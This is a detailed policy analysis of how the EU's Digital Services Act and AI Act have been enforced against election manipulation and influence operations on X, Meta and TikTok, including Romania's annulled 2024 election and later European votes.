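- X sold its "verified" badge to anyone who paid, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account. The Act does not require platforms to verify users, but it forbids them to claim falsely that they have done so.
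- X's advertising archive was slow and incomplete. It left out the content and topic of advertisements and the legal entity that paid for them.
- X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting public data independently, for instance with software that copies posts from the site, and its application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

All three breaches have some bearing on foreign operations. A contractor who imitates a newspaper could buy a badge to make the imitation more convincing. If the contractor also bought advertisements, a journalist could not have learned from the archive who had paid for them. The Commission itself described advertising archives as critical for detecting "coordinated information operations" as well as scams. The breaches therefore affected how easily outsiders could find operations on X, but they are not evidence of how many operations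 X missed or how competent its own investigators were.

The decision gave X 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmark, and 90 to submit an action plan for the archive and data access. The Commission accepted the plan on 15 July 2026. BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reported that X had by then renamed its "verified" users "premium" users. X has six months to carry out the rest of the plan, subject to an outside audit. If it keeps to that schedule, researchers will have the improved access by mid-January 2027, about 37 months after the case began. X appealed the fine in February, and *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US government now supports the appeal.

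The part of the case against X that concerns manipulation was still open when the Commission announced the fine, and BSS reported in July 2026 that the Commission had not completed the 2023 investigation. The Commission has issued no preliminary findings on manipulation in almost three years, so X has not yet had to answer a formal accusation about it.

In January 2026 the Commission broadened its investigation of X by opening a case about Grok, the platform's built-in AI chatbot, after the chatbot generated sexualised images of real people. According to Pingen, the Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before introducing it, as Article 34 requires for a feature that could have a critical impact. The Commission also extended the 2023 proceedings to cover more of X's recommender systems. This extension may matter more for influence operations than the checkmark, because the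 recommender system determines whether posts promoted by fake accounts reach real users. But it also prolonged a case that was already two years old.

### The case against Meta

The Commission opened its case against Meta on 30 April 2024, five weeks before the European Parliament elections. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen presented it as a defence of citizens against "targeted disinformation and manipulation by third countries", as quoted by PubAffairs Bruxelles. The suspected breaches concerned deceptive advertising, disinformation and Meta's practice of recommending political content less than other posts.

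The Commission also objected that Meta was phasing out CrowdTangle without an adequate replacement just before an election. Journalists and researchers could use the tool to track in real time which public posts were spreading. Other parts of the case concerned access to public data, the system for reporting illegal content and the handling of complaints.

The more procedural of these produced results first. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta made it too difficult to report illegal content, to challenge moderation decisions and to obtain public data for research. Thirteen months later Meta settled the first two points. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated 30 November 2026, the company has four months to give users accessible ways to report content and to complain.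 The complaints system also matters for countering influence operations, because genuine users whom a platform mistakes for fakes need a quick way to get their accounts back.

On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) states that millions of these advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Many used AI-generated or manipulated material to suggest that a public figure had made money from an investment. The Commission found provisionally that Meta had not properly assessed these tactics and had failed to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that posted the advertisements in bulk, often automatically.

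This is the closest the Commission has come to the kind of case it would need against a platform that neglects influence operations. It relies on Articles 34 and 35 and concerns fake accounts, automation and impersonation. The Commission argues that Meta identified the risk, which then remained largely unchanged over its first four annual risk reports, and that Meta failed to learn from experience. It could easily make the same argument about a platform that reports the same fake-account problem every year and responds with the same measures. One suggested remedy, checking who is behind an advertisement, would hinder propaganda contractors as well as fraudsters.

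Unlike scam advertisements, however, political propaganda is mostly legal. Scam victims can also show how much money they lost, and banks can supply records of the payments, but no comparable record shows that propaganda changed a vote. The findings are also provisional, and Meta can still contest them or offer commitments.

The Commission has announced no conclusions on the parts of the Meta case that concern disinformation, political content and the replacement for CrowdTangle, two and a half years after the European Parliament elections that made the case urgent.

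### Faster cases against online shops

The Commission has fined two online marketplaces more heavily than X. It fined Temu €200 million on 28 May 2026 for failing to properly assess the risks of illegal products on its site, and AliExpress €550 million on 20 July for failing both to assess and to reduce such risks. These decisions rest on the same articles that would apply to an influence operation. They suggest that the risk duties are specific enough to support large fines, although an EU court may still have to confirm this.

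The sale of illegal products is easier to prove than manipulation. An investigator can buy a toy and have a laboratory test it for banned chemicals. If 20 of 100 toys fail and the platform's risk report describes the problem as minor, the report is evidently wrong. But without the platform's own data, an investigator who finds 100 suspicious accounts can rarely prove that they are working together.

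The cases differ considerably in length, as the table shows. Lengths are measured from the day the Commission opened proceedings and rounded to the nearest month.

| Case | Time to preliminary findings | Time to fine or binding commitments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok Lite | None issued | 3 |
| Temu, illegal products | 9 | 19 |
| TikTok, advertising archive | 15 | 22 |
| X, transparency | 7 | 24 |
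| AliExpress, illegal products | 15 | 28 |
| Meta, reporting and complaints | 18 | 31 |
| Meta, scam advertisements | 31 | Undecided |
| TikTok, election risks | None after 24 | Undecided |
| X, information manipulation | None after 36 | Undecided |

All of these cases except TikTok Lite took longer than any election campaign. A fine can give a platform a reason to prepare better for the next election, but it comes too late to protect the one that prompted the investigation. Investigations can also have some effect before they end, as when TikTok withdrew its rewards. Ongoing investigations may also have prompted platforms to improve their measures against manipulation, but the public record contains no equally clear example.

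### The national coordinators

The Commission depends on the national Digital Services Coordinators for evidence and contact with the courts. Complaints from the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators contributed to its findings on Meta's scam advertisements. Coordinators can also apply the Act's more general rules to very large platforms. In May 2026 the Irish coordinator opened investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram make it too hard for users to choose a feed that isn't based on profiling.

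Many of the coordinators were slow to start work. In July 2024 the Commission opened infringement proceedings against six member states: Belgium, Croatia, Spain, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden (Agence Europe, *European Commission orders six Member States to designate national DSA coordinator*). They had either not appointed a coordinator by the February deadline or not given it the necessary resources.

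Democracy Reporting International's *From Policy to Practice* describes three focus groups with 12 people, eight of whom worked for coordinators in six countries. Delays in passing national laws had led many coordinators to rely on informal enforcement, which probably means persuasion more than orders and fines. Participants also reported too few resources and difficulty recruiting staff, and they had little confidence in the trusted flagger system. Eight officials are a small sample, and the discussions took place in the Act's first year of full application. But heise online's *Many EU states slip up when applying the platform rules* reports that an investigation by the civil rights group Liberties also found significant challenges to coordinators' independence and effectiveness in several countries.

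For a broader survey, *DSA implementation in practice* (2026), MedDMO questioned 14 of the EU's 27 national coordinators between 3 June and 15 July to examine how national institutions, resources and coordination shape the Act's daily operation. MedDMO is a regional hub of the EU's network for research on disinformation. It describes the survey as exploratory and the results as a first wave, so they are better suited to identifying common problems than to ranking countries. The survey also relies on self-reporting, and coordinators have an obvious reason to report staff shortages but may not have one to report a lack of independence.

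Weak national coordinators are a particular problem for countries whose languages have few speakers. The Commission probably has few investigators who can read Latvian or Maltese, so it needs someone in Latvia or Malta to notice that a platform's detection is worse there. Mattioli (2025) warns that problems in implementing the Act could undermine this cooperation and make enforcement less effective and consistent.

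### Why is there no decision on manipulation?

Difficulty of proof is probably part of the answer, and the X case is the best evidence for it. The Commission opened the transparency and manipulation strands of that case on the same day. It completed the first in 24 months but has not reached preliminary findings on the second after almost 36. A general shortage of staff or fear of American retaliation might have slowed both, but it is not obvious why either would have held up only one. The strands do differ in what the Commission has to prove. Anyone could buy a badge and show that X did not check identities, but nobody outside X knows how many coordinated accounts it fails to catch.

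Yet the Commission has pursued other harms that are hard to prove. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay and its recommender system affect users' wellbeing. The effect of a feed on a teenager's mental health is not obviously easier to measure than the effect of fake accounts on public debate. In both cases the Commission can base its case on the platform's failure to assess the risk, without proving how much harm resulted.

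The Commission's priorities seem to matter too. Between February and early November 2026 it announced six sets of preliminary findings against very large platforms, all concerning the protection of minors, addictive design or mental health. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), a post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, also presents the year's enforcement mainly in terms of children's safety and addictive design. The Commission clearly had enough people to pursue several difficult cases at once, but assigned them to other subjects. There are good reasons to put children first, but doing so leaves fewer people for the election cases.

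Staffing explains the overall pace of enforcement better than the order of cases. Euronews' *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026) reports on a paper that recommends a separate EU agency to enforce the digital rules. Such an agency might keep specialists on elections and influence operations who would not have to switch cases when priorities change. It would not by itself make coordination between accounts easier to prove, and it would take years to set up.

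Some critics instead think the Commission is too cautious. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, points out that the Commission announced its first fine in a press release on a Friday afternoon but did not publish the decision. The US House of Representatives published it in January. When EU DisinfoLab, which Alaphilippe runs, asked why the Commission had not published the decision, it answered that doing so could make companies less willing to cooperate. That is a strange concern, since the Commission can compel companies to answer. Keeping the decision secret also made it harder to rebut the claim that the EU had fined X for its users' opinions.

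But Alaphilippe considers the decision itself solid. It drew on internal documents from X and evidence from civil society groups, and rejected X's argument that the Act needed more guidelines before the Commission could enforce it. His criticism is therefore mainly of how the Commission communicates, so it is weaker evidence about how the Commission chooses its cases.

Some legal caution is sensible because the first decision on manipulation will almost certainly go to court, and a defeat could discourage similar cases for years. A thorough investigation is worth some delay, but three years without even preliminary findings is hard to justify on that ground alone. Preliminary findings would not commit the Commission to a fine, and X and other platforms would at least learn what it considers inadequate.

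## How did the rules work in Romania and in later elections?

The Commission has opened one DSA case over suspected manipulation of a particular national election, Romania's presidential election of November 2024. Two years later, the Commission has not reached a conclusion. Later votes in Germany, Poland, Czechia and Spain caused much less alarm, though possibly for reasons that have little to do with the DSA.

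### From the first round to the rerun

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent nationalist whom most polls had put below 10%, came first with about 23% of the vote. Elena Lasconi, a liberal, came second with about 19%. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending and had campaigned largely on TikTok.

Two days later 21 Romanian civil society organisations published an open letter about the platforms' role. *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024) reports that they blamed TikTok, but also blamed the Commission and ANCOM, Romania's Digital Services Coordinator, for failing to engage with platforms early or openly enough. The Commission sent TikTok a request for information on 29 November.

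On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote, and payments to people who promoted Georgescu. The next day the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data on election risks. The order covered national elections in the EU from 24 November 2024 to 31 March 2025, so it also protected evidence about the German election in February.

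On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the election, two days before the run-off and after Romanians abroad had started voting in it. The court applied Romanian electoral law, not the DSA. Albert notes that the court relied partly on intelligence findings that Russian operations had manipulated social media to promote Georgescu.

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December, 23 days after the first round. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier later explained that it had first needed to analyse the documents from Bucharest, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Opening a case in 23 days was quick by the Commission's standards, but the run-off was due 14 days after the first round. If the court had not intervened, Romania would have elected a president before the proceedings began.

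In March 2025 the Romanian election authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. George Simion, another nationalist, won the first round on 4 May with 41%, then lost the run-off on 18 May to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4% to 53.6%. The court did not annul this result.

Too much else changed between the two elections for them to serve as a before-and-after test of the DSA. The leading candidate of 2024 was no longer running, and the authorities, journalists and voters were all on the alert. Nationalist support also persisted. Georgescu and Simion won about 37% between them in November 2024, and Simion alone won 41% in May. This suggests that most of the support was genuine by then, although manipulation in 2024 may have helped to build it.

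### Who ran the accounts, and who paid?

There is good evidence that people coordinated to promote Georgescu and that some of them received money. It is less clear how many of the accounts were fake, and the public evidence does not establish who directed them.

Some of the coordination took place on Telegram. Albert cites an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, which found that Telegram channels sent campaign material to thousands of volunteers. The organisers told them to personalise each item before posting it, for example by cropping a video differently or writing a new caption, so that TikTok's filters would not flag 3,000 copies of the same clip as spam.

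Rules against coordinated inauthentic behaviour do not easily cover this tactic. A volunteer who posts under her own name because she likes the candidate is not hiding who runs her account, even if someone else wrote the post. Albert points out that such political coordination is not necessarily illegal. Yet TikTok's recommender system may count 3,000 organised posts as 3,000 separate signs of popularity, much as it would if bots had published them.

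Some promoters also received money, although TikTok prohibits political advertising. According to the declassified notes, one TikTok user gave other users $381,000 in the month before the vote. Prosecutors later investigated a Romanian businessman over these payments. In a separate campaign, influencers described the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters then named Georgescu under their videos.

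At least part of the money for that campaign came from within Romania. In December 2024 the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, had paid for it. The party acknowledged hiring the agency but denied meaning to help Georgescu. If the denial is true, somebody may have hijacked the campaign by flooding the comments, and the influencers may not have known whom they were promoting.

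Russia's role is plausible but harder to establish. The declassified notes compared the methods with Russian campaigns in neighbouring countries but contained no proof that Moscow had paid for or controlled the TikTok accounts. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general described a wider Russian campaign when he indicted Georgescu over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment. Georgescu denies wrongdoing. The authorities may hold stronger evidence that they cannot publish without exposing their sources.

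The gap matters most for the annulment. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, advised that courts should not annul elections based solely on classified intelligence, because the public has to be able to check the reasons. The gap matters much less for the case against TikTok, because Article 34 applies regardless of who ran or paid for the accounts.

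Albert cites an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, which found that TikTok's "For You" feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi. He considers it an open question how much of this was due to manipulation rather than to what users liked. If a video gets 10,000 fake likes and the feed then shows it to a million people, 80,000 of them may like it sincerely. Only one in nine likes would then be fake, even though the fake likes led the feed to promote the video. But a popular video might have reached the same million people without fake likes, and an outsider with a few test accounts cannot tell the two cases apart.

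Albert also cites an investigation by the research company CheckFirst into influence campaigns that targeted Romanians through Meta's platforms, repeatedly broke Meta's advertising rules and showed signs of coordination with Google Ads. Telegram had not been designated as a very large platform, so it had no duty to assess election risks. The Commission could therefore examine how TikTok handled the volunteers' videos, but it could not use the same articles to examine whether Telegram should have noticed the channels that organised the volunteers.

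### TikTok's figures and defence

On 6 December 2024, the day of the annulment, TikTok published a statement describing its election measures in Romania, including the disruption of several small covert networks. It updated the statement on 17 December. In an April 2025 report under the disinformation code, cited by DailyBusiness.ro, TikTok put the 2024 total at six covert networks aimed specifically at Romanians.

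The largest network, according to TikTok, had about 27,000 accounts. They worked through a seller of fake engagement and posted comments promoting both Georgescu and Simion's party. TikTok reported the network in December, after the first round. The number is close to the 25,000 in the intelligence notes, but TikTok did not publish the account names, so outsiders cannot check how far the two groups overlap.

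The six removals support TikTok's claim that it had people looking for manipulation in Romania. But their value as a defence depends on when TikTok removed each network and how many real users had already seen the videos the network promoted.

TikTok can make a reasonable case for its procedures. Its 2023 risk assessment classed election misinformation as a "Tier 1" priority and described measures it could adjust as the risk changed. TikTok could also argue that influencers who hide that they were paid are hard for any platform to catch. A video praising honesty in politics looks the same whether or not someone paid for it.

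The annual audit should have helped to test this defence, but TikTok's auditor, KPMG, declined to give an opinion on how the company managed these risks. It declined because the Commission had already opened proceedings over its doubts about the same measures that the audit was meant to check. According to Albert, KPMG said that it needed documents explaining the reasons for the proceedings or the criteria behind them.

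### The case under Articles 34 and 35

The Commission suspects that TikTok failed to assess and reduce election risks properly, in breach of Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1). The case mainly concerns TikTok's recommender system, particularly the risk that coordinated or automated accounts exploit it, and TikTok's policy on political advertisements and paid political content. For both, the Commission is also examining whether TikTok took enough account of regional and linguistic differences between elections.

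The advertising part is probably easier to prove. TikTok already prohibited paid political content, so the Commission can ask how it enforced the ban. Useful evidence includes how many moderators understood Romanian, whether they searched for campaigns that used the same script, and how TikTok handled reports of such campaigns. If 100 influencers had posted nearly identical text within a week and TikTok had no way to notice, it would be hard to call its enforcement effective.

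To assess TikTok's recommender system, the Commission would need the company's internal records. They might show, for example, that accounts TikTok later removed had supplied 40% of the early engagement on Georgescu's most successful videos, and that the system had relied on this engagement to recommend the videos. That would be strong evidence of a weakness in the system. If the share was 1%, the removals would do little to explain why he became popular.

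On 8 October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro, Regnier said that other European elections could provide more evidence of how TikTok and other platforms behave during campaigns. Such evidence could strengthen the case. If TikTok had found a comparable network within two days in Germany but only after the vote in Romania, the difference would suggest that it gave the Romanian election less attention. But waiting for more evidence could also delay a decision indefinitely, because there will always be another election.

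Costache (2026), in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*, reported that the investigation was still under way the next day and that the Commission was still requesting information from TikTok. Meanwhile, the Commission has issued five other sets of preliminary findings against the company. Lupu (2026), in *Setările TikTok pun în pericol siguranța minorilor*, and Sîrbu (2026), in *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*, reported the two most recent.

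| Preliminary findings against TikTok | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| 15 May 2025 | Advertising archive |
| 24 October 2025 | Researchers' access to public data |
| 6 February 2026 | Addictive design |
| 24 July 2026 | Unsafe settings on minors' accounts |
| 6 November 2026 | The "rabbit hole" effect of recommendations |

None of these is a finding on elections, and the Commission had announced none by 5 December 2026. The November findings may still be useful to the election case because they concern the same recommender system. A platform that does not understand how its feed leads teenagers to ever more extreme videos may not understand how organised accounts can exploit it either. But the Commission would have to prove this separately, because the election case is about how the feed responds to fake interest rather than genuine interest.

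TikTok has made one legally enforceable change that is relevant to influence operations. In December 2025 the Commission accepted its commitments to show advertisements in full in its advertising archive, including the links in them, and to add them within 24 hours. This change came from the separate case opened in February 2024 and would not have exposed the Romanian influencers, who were not paid through TikTok's advertising system. The Commission has accepted no binding commitments from TikTok on elections.

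TikTok also reported under the disinformation code on its measures for the Romanian vote. But Global Witness repeated its experiment before the May 2025 rerun and again found that TikTok recommended much more far-right political content than other political content to its test accounts. TikTok disputed the method. The result does not prove manipulation, because the test used only a few new accounts and the far-right candidate was also the most popular one in the first round. It does suggest that the pattern that had caused concern persisted after five months of formal proceedings.

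### Germany, Poland and Czechia in 2025

Germany had more time to prepare for its election on 23 February 2025. On 31 January the Bundesnetzagentur, its Digital Services Coordinator, held a stress test with the Commission and companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X. In these tests, officials describe an invented incident and the companies explain how they would respond. Officials can learn, for example, that a platform has nobody on duty on a Saturday night, or that two authorities each expect the other to report a fake video. Because nobody attacks the real service, the test does not measure how many fake accounts the platform misses.

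Real attacks were already under way. In January the newsroom Correctiv and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, exposed more than 100 German-language websites that they linked to Storm-1516, a Russian operation. The operators had built many of the sites in advance to publish invented stories about politicians later. Days before the vote, fake videos seemed to show Leipzig ballot papers that left out the far-right party AfD, and Hamburg election workers destroying votes for it. Local authorities denied the stories, and the interior ministry attributed the videos to Storm-1516 before polling day.

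The public response was fairly successful, but most of it did not come from the platforms. Journalists found the websites, and election officials explained the ballots. The AfD won 20.8%, close to its level in the polls, so the result gave no obvious sign of a last-minute shift. The government formally blamed Russia for the campaign only in December 2025, almost ten months after the vote, so an authority that waited for that degree of certainty before alerting a platform would act too late.

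In Poland, which voted on 18 May and 1 June 2025, the digital affairs minister warned of an unprecedented Russian attempt to interfere. On 14 May, in one of the campaign's most prominent cases, the state research institute NASK reported political advertisements on Facebook that may have been paid for with foreign money. The accounts behind them had spent more in a week than any candidate's official committee. Contrary to the expected pattern, the advertisements appeared to favour Rafał Trzaskowski, the liberal candidate, and journalists connected them to people at a Polish campaign group and to a company in Vienna.

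NASK reported the accounts to Meta four days before the first round. A public advertising archive lets researchers add up such spending without the platform's help, though it cannot show who is behind a front company. Authorities looking only for pro-Russian messages would have missed this case, which also shows why a content-neutral rule is valuable.

Poland's government was poorly placed to use the DSA. On 7 May, 11 days before the first round, the Commission decided to take Poland to the EU's Court of Justice because it had not designated and empowered a Digital Services Coordinator. The same action covered four other countries, including Czechia and Spain, which had appointed coordinators but not given them all the necessary powers. Platforms still had to comply with Articles 34 and 35 in these countries, but the national authorities were less able to help enforce the Act.

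Czechia held its parliamentary election on 3 and 4 October 2025. *The Czech Republic Election Country Report* by FIMI-ISAC, a group of organisations that track foreign interference, found that networks linked to Russia had tried to undermine trust in the voting. It detected no coordinated operation capable of influencing the result. It credited strong cooperation between Czech institutions, the media and civil society with helping to keep the election orderly.

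Even so, according to Alliance4Europe's *Assessment of Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference*, sites such as neČT24 and the Pravda network republished Russian material on a large scale, and coordinated groups of accounts on TikTok, X and Telegram helped to spread it. The sites disguised where the material came from, which researchers call content laundering. For example, a Russian state outlet might publish a story, a Czech-language site might copy it without naming the source, and local accounts might then share what looks like a Czech article. A platform could remove those accounts, but it could not stop the site from publishing.

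Shortly before the vote, Czech researchers at the Centre for Online Risk Research identified nearly 300 anonymous TikTok accounts that promoted pro-Russian messages or radical parties. The accounts drew five to nine million views a week in a country of fewer than 11 million people, but the number of viewers may have been much smaller. Seven million views might mean that 700,000 people each saw ten videos, many of them by accident or because they already agreed with the messages. The researchers did not show that a foreign state ran the accounts.

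These figures make it harder to interpret the finding that no operation could influence the result. The finding may be correct, since even a large number of views can leave votes unchanged. But outsiders rarely know who watched a video or what they thought afterwards, so experts have to rely partly on judgment to decide whether an operation was "capable of influencing" the result. The finding is better evidence that the monitors saw no shock like Romania's than that Czech voters were unaffected.

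### Spain in November 2026

Spain had newer tools for its early general election on 29 November 2026, but some arrived late. Europa Press' *Bruselas revisa medidas contra injerencias online en campañas electorales ante la sofisticación* (2026) reported that the Commission had put its revised election guidelines out for consultation less than three weeks before the vote. Platforms therefore had no final version to follow.

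Spain's coordinator, the competition authority CNMC, also lacked full powers. CNMC's *Memoria 2025* states that Spain had not yet passed a law giving it all the powers the DSA provides for, although it had handled 70 complaints that year. In June 2026 the government was still negotiating over the legislation, according to Qué!'s *La renovación de la CNMC* (2026).

The CNMC was still able to hold a round table before the vote, at which Google, Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, Wikimedia and X explained how they would reduce election risks (Europa Press' *Google, Meta, TikTok o X exponen ante CNMC medidas para mitigar riesgos* (2026)). A round table is easier to organise than a stress test but demands less of the companies, because they can describe their procedures without applying them to a difficult case.

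A week after the news of the round table, researchers exposed a campaign by Matryoshka, a Russian bot network. *La operación rusa 'Matrioska' lanza una campaña para interferir en las elecciones* (2026), by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, describes videos that copied the design of *El País*, *El Mundo* and other media. The bots spread the videos mainly on X and Bluesky. The bots also typically ask newsrooms and fact-checkers to verify the material. These requests may waste the checkers' time and give a false story publicity that the bots cannot produce themselves.

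The claims were fairly crude. One video made to look like a France 24 report showed a Barcelona economist calling for Catalan independence and the division of Germany into East and West. Another, in the style of the news agency AFP, stated without a source that 71% of Europeans did not believe elections could improve their situation. The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) also found fake covers of French newspapers, including one with the headline "Elections Will Change Nothing". Most Spanish voters do not read French newspapers such as *La Croix*, so the operators may also have had France's 2027 presidential election in mind. The Insider had reported on the same network in Hungary before its April 2026 election.

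By 11 November, 18 days before the vote, X had removed several of the posts and suspended some of the accounts for breaking its rules, according to Maldita.es. That was much better than finding the accounts after the vote. But the activist group Antibot4Navalny was already tracking the network publicly, and nobody has published a count of the accounts X missed.

On 24 November, after the removals and five days before the vote, Euronews' *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) described the election as marred by online disinformation. Such coverage warns voters, but it can also make a weak operation look more important than it is. The Insider's detailed account of the videos gives no viewing figures, so it is good evidence of what the network was trying to do but not of how many Spaniards it reached.

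The DSA was also prominent during the Spanish campaign for a different reason. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reported that the government wanted TikTok temporarily suspended after Maldita.es found child sexual abuse material on it. Much of the political pressure on the company just before the vote concerned this issue. *Garantías, transparencia y freno a los bulos* (Castejón Rico, 2026) told Spanish readers that platforms faced fines in the millions if they failed to monitor content before the election. That overstates the duty, since the DSA imposes no general obligation to monitor.

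### The FIMI Defenders project

The FIMI Defenders for Election Integrity project, which FIMI-ISAC coordinates, provides the most systematic comparison of recent elections. It runs from January 2025 to January 2027, according to EU DisinfoLab, and has published country reports on elections including those in Germany and Poland (*FIMI Defenders for Election Integrity*). Its partners monitor an election campaign together, record incidents and alert others to them during the campaign.

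The project's largest described effort was in Moldova, outside the EU. DFRLab's *Lessons on countering foreign manipulation from Moldova’s 2025 elections* (2025) draws on more than 30 organisations, which produced 22 incident alerts. Both foreign and domestic actors tried to influence the vote, using disinformation and coordinated inauthentic behaviour among other methods. The 22 alerts are not a count of all operations, since one alert might concern a single fake video and another a network of hundreds of accounts. A country with 30 organisations watching will also report more incidents than a country with three.

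In December 2025, EU DisinfoLab (2025) brought together a year of this monitoring from four countries and looked beyond individual incidents for systemic violations and possible breaches of the DSA. This is the right level for applying the Act, because if partners in three EU countries each report the same kind of network and the platform removes only the accounts they listed each time, the cause is more likely to be the platform's system than one moderator's mistake.

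EU DisinfoLab notes that its report is not a legal assessment and builds on secondary material from partner organisations. It could identify behaviour that looked like a breach, but it could not inspect a platform's internal warnings or hear its defence. The partners also chose what to look for, so the report cannot establish how common such failures are. The Moldovan incidents fall outside the DSA, though they can show the Commission how a platform's worldwide systems behave under pressure.

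The project also has targets of training at least 200people, halving the cost of monitoring and making monitoring 60% more effective. If it met them, coordinators with few staff might benefit most, because a well-documented alert from a local group would save them much of the initial work.

### Why a quiet election is weak evidence

Serious disruption is uncommon even without good rules, so an election without it is weak evidence that the rules work. Suppose that an obviously disruptive operation would hit one election in ten without the DSA, and one in twenty if the Act works. The chance of a quiet election would then be 95% if the Act works and 90% if it does nothing. Someone who initially thought the Act was as likely to work as not should be about 51% confident that it works after one quiet election, and about 55% after four. It would take 41 quiet elections in a row to reach 90%.

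Romania would count in the other direction. With the same invented numbers, one disrupted election and four quiet ones would leave that person about 38% confident. The exact figure means little, since nobody knows the true rates and the elections are not independent. But a handful of elections clearly cannot settle the matter, and even Romania's does not prove the DSA useless. Albert considered it premature to say in December 2024 that the DSA had failed, because its enforcers were still getting started and nobody could know whether stronger measures would have changed the result.

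An election can also avoid serious disruption from disinformation for reasons unrelated to platform regulation. The Matryoshka videos in Spain may have been too implausible to persuade many people, and in Germany local officials quickly explained why the ballot videos were false. A foreign government may also decide that an election isn't worth much effort, for instance because every likely winner has the same policy on Ukraine.

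Monitors may miss an operation too. Matryoshka is unusually easy to find because it contacts fact-checkers and reuses a recognisable style. A contractor who pays 50 real influencers through a local agency leaves much less for outsiders to notice, and may well be more persuasive. In Romania, the payments attracted widespread attention only after Georgescu had won the first round. If he had finished third, observers might have considered the election campaign uneventful.

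Comparing how platforms perform against similar operations over time would provide better evidence. If a platform took 12 days to find a network before one election and two days before the next, and the number of real users who saw the material fell from 600,000 to 20,000, its defences would probably have improved. Regulators would still need to know whether the second network was easier to catch, and whether the platform had changed its system because of the DSA. The platforms hold most of the records that could answer these questions.

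## What does the AI Act add, and who is responsible for what chatbots repeat?

The DSA mostly applies once a fake video is on a platform. The AI Act applies earlier, to the company that supplied the AI tool and the person who used it to make the video. It also covers chatbots, which can repeat a foreign government's claims to their users even when no fake accounts are involved.

### Who has to do what, and from when

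The AI Act's strictest rule is the ban on harmful manipulation in Article 5. It forbids anyone to supply or use an AI system that relies on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A fake video of a candidate in hospital is deceptive, but an authority would also have to show that it impaired voters' ability to make an informed decision, that they decided differently as a result, and that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. Those effects are very hard to prove, and a company can break the Act's other rules without changing anyone's mind.

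A newer ban is narrower but easier to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. Since 2 December, it has banned people who use AI professionally from making realistic sexual images or videos of an identifiable person without that person's consent. Such material can be used to smear a politician, and authorities can act against it without evidence about voters.

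Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give bots on social networks as an example, and add that an AI agent should disclose whom it is acting for. A language model that argues with voters while posing as a retired nurse from Leipzig would fail to make either disclosure.

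Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must also mark the output in a form that software can read, and offer a way to detect the mark. Deployers must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear without a special tool. They must also disclose that AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform the public about a matter of public interest. This last duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The operators of a fake newspaper would find this exemption hard to claim.

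The European Commission interprets the word "deepfake" broadly. It covers videos of invented people who could plausibly exist, and the deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. An invented economist in a fake France 24 report would count, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not. Obvious satire needs only a discreet disclosure that does not spoil the joke.

The high-risk rules in Annex III cover AI systems intended to influence an election result or how people vote. They leave out tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a canvasser's route. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, document their work and allow for human oversight. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to December 2027, after France's presidential election. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design later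 changes significantly.

The last set of rules applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Every signatory to its safety chapter must examine four risks, including harmful manipulation along with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or important decision-makers. Signatories must estimate how much a model would help with this and decide before release whether the risk is acceptable.

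This makes sense for a model that could hold persuasive personal conversations with a million voters. It is less useful against the cheap fake videos that most operations produce. Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies signed early, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Meta refused, and xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign must still obey the law.

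| Rule | Whom it binds | Applies from | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Ban on sexual deepfakes without consent | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
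| Machine-readable marks | Providers | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) | €15 million or 3% |
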